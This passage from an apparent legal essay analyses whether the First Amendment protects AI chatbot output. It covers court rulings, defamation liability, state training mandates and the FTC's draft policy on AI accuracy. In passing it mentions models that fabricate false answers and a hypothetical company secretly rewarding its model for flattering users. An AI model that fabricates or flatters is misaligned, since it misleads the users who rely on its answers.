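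Scholars disagree about whether and how the First Amendment protects AI output, a debate Aswad (2026) describes in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*. The ACLU (2026) takes the middle position that some uses of AI are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not.

### What judges have said so far

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state can't interfere just to get a better balance of views. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without finally deciding whether the laws were valid.

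The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online, without applying the company's own standards. By analogy, a developer whose annotators follow detailed written instructions would have a better claim to be exercising editorial judgment than one that rewards whatever gets a thumbs-up. But *Moody* concerned how platforms arrange other people's posts, while a chatbot writes new text.

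Four justices raised doubts about AI in separate opinions, which Volokh quotes. Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model decide which posts are hateful. She asked whether any human had then made an expressive choice. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, asked whether an algorithm's decisions are as expressive as a person's if even its programmers don't understand them. Volokh notes that similar arguments apply when AI writes the content. The Court did not answer these questions.

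A federal judge in Florida faced the issue more directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed it to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its app to video games and other expressive media but, in her view, had not explained why a language model's words count as speech. She let most of the suit continue, including product liability claims about the app's design.

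Her ruling did not establish that AI output lacks protection, since the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no appeals court will review her reasoning in that case.

### Four rules under both views

| Rule | If the First Amendment generally protects AI output | If Salib is right |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for a defamatory falsehood | Allowed, with proof of fault | Allowed, perhaps even without fault |
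| Voluntary safe harbor | Probably allowed if its conditions are neutral | Allowed |
| Duty to train with human feedback | Doubtful, especially if the law says what to reward | Probably allowed if the training works |
| Duty to train toward state-approved answers | Almost certainly not allowed | Probably not allowed |

#### Defamation and the safe harbor

Volokh thinks the usual exception for defamation applies to AI output, so Walters and Robby Starbuck could still have sued even if that output were protected. They would have had to prove the same degree of fault as in a suit against a newspaper. Because *Gertz* rules out liability without fault, this requirement is an obstacle for bills that would make developers liable however careful they were, at least for harm to reputation. Salib's view would largely remove this obstacle, because the fault rules exist to avoid deterring protected speakers,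 and he thinks the government may deter a speaker that has no rights.

The 2023 safe harbor proposal has a similar problem. It would judge a developer by its design practices instead of its state of mind, even when a public figure sues. If AI output has full protection, a public figure must still prove actual malice, and no statute can remove that requirement. Lemley and Henderson helped write both the article proposing the design test and another whose reasoning could make it unconstitutional for public figures. The conflict may not be complete, since the second article allows that AI speech might face slightly more restrictions in some situations. The conflict does not arise for private plaintiffs, who need to prove only negligence.

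The safe harbor itself is easier to defend, because it restricts nobody's speech. A developer that dislikes the conditions can decline them and face ordinary liability. But the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a benefit conditional on agreement with its views. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A state could probably offer protection to developers that give annotators time and sources to check accusations, but it would risk violating the First Amendment if it protected only developers whose models praise the governor.

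#### A duty to train

If Volokh and colleagues are right, a law requiring feedback training would be much like one requiring newspapers to employ fact-checkers. The state could argue that it was regulating a procedure and leaving the content to the developer. This argument would be fairly strong for a rule giving annotators access to sources, but much weaker for a rule about which answers they must prefer.

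If a court decided that the law regulated speech because of its content, it would apply strict scrutiny. The state would have to show that the law served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. Developers would point to less intrusive options, such as defamation suits or publishing a model's error rates. Volokh and colleagues think that some disclosure requirements may be constitutional, particularly because information about a model helps the listeners whose rights they emphasize.

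The mandate would fare better under Salib's approach. He expects rules against false output to survive if legislators focus on factual accuracy and do not enforce "orthodoxy of opinion." But if the court used intermediate scrutiny, the state would still need to show that the required training served its purpose. Additional ordinary RLHF made the Llama model give more wrong answers, so a law that simply required RLHF might burden developers without reducing falsehoods.

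The state could require developers to reward models more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. That would make the law more effective, but the state would then be deciding which answers annotators should prefer. This is the feature of the law most likely to trigger strict scrutiny if the output or the ratings count as speech.

#### State-approved answers

A law requiring models to give the government's answer on a disputed question would discriminate between viewpoints, which courts almost never allow when speech is protected. It would probably also fail if a court treated AI as a tool for speech, because the state's purpose would be to suppress disagreement.

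Salib's other test offers less protection. The government excluded the Belgian Marxist under a law aimed at people who advocated communism, so the court upheld a restriction based on political viewpoint. Salib would limit rules on false output to statements that are "legitimately false, as opposed to ideologically disfavored," but the test he borrows does not include that limit. A court could avoid the problem by confining the case to immigration, where judges usually defer to the government, and relying on *Lamont* to decide what Americans may read at home.

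The federal government has more freedom to require truthfulness in the models it buys for itself. Being a customer doesn't let it dictate what a developer's models tell everyone else.

### The federal challenge to state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 as part of a push for one national AI policy. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models." The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the theory is that a company deceives its customers if it changes truthful answers to satisfy a state.

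Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the order's example was Colorado's AI Act. The law banned "algorithmic discrimination," meaning AI output that might lead to decisions disfavoring people. Colorado has since changed the law, which the FTC describes as revised, while Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) describes the original regulations as already repealed.

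The FTC released its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, months after the order's 90-day deadline. The draft, as reprinted by Compliance Alliance (2026), warns that a company could deceive consumers by steering its model contrary to their reasonable expectations, even if it does so to comply with state law. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, fabrications caused by technical limits would not in themselves violate the FTC Act, but a company could violate it by overstating how rarely its model makes mistakes.

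A company could avoid deception by telling users what it had done. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes prominent, persistent notices that the model prioritizes compliance with state law over consumers' expectations of accuracy. If a company can obey both state and federal law by posting such a notice, the two do not unavoidably conflict, which weakens the case for overriding state laws.

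Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* concludes that the draft makes no meaningful argument for overriding state law. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that the established arguments for doing so fit poorly with the FTC Act. Before the draft appeared, Jung (2026) had warned in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that the agency's power was limited.

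The public comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal a month later. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets the law, and would not bind courts or cancel a state statute.

The proposal raises a free speech problem because the FTC would have to decide which outputs are accurate. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the draft misunderstands how developers build AI systems, since feedback training is itself a form of steering and a base model is not an accurate original that later training corrupts. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that advertised accuracy while secretly rewarding its model for flattering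 users, because the government can punish false advertising.

A state mandate to reduce fabrication would mostly remove false answers, so it would not be an obvious target of the executive order. But it could also remove some true answers, as the highest reward for abstention did in the Llama experiment, and an opponent could call those answers truthful output that the state had suppressed. Under the FTC's draft, a developer could probably protect itself by telling users that its model declines to answer when unsure. If a state instead required an approved answer to a political question, disclosing this to users might satisfy the FTC, but it would not cure the First Amendment violation.
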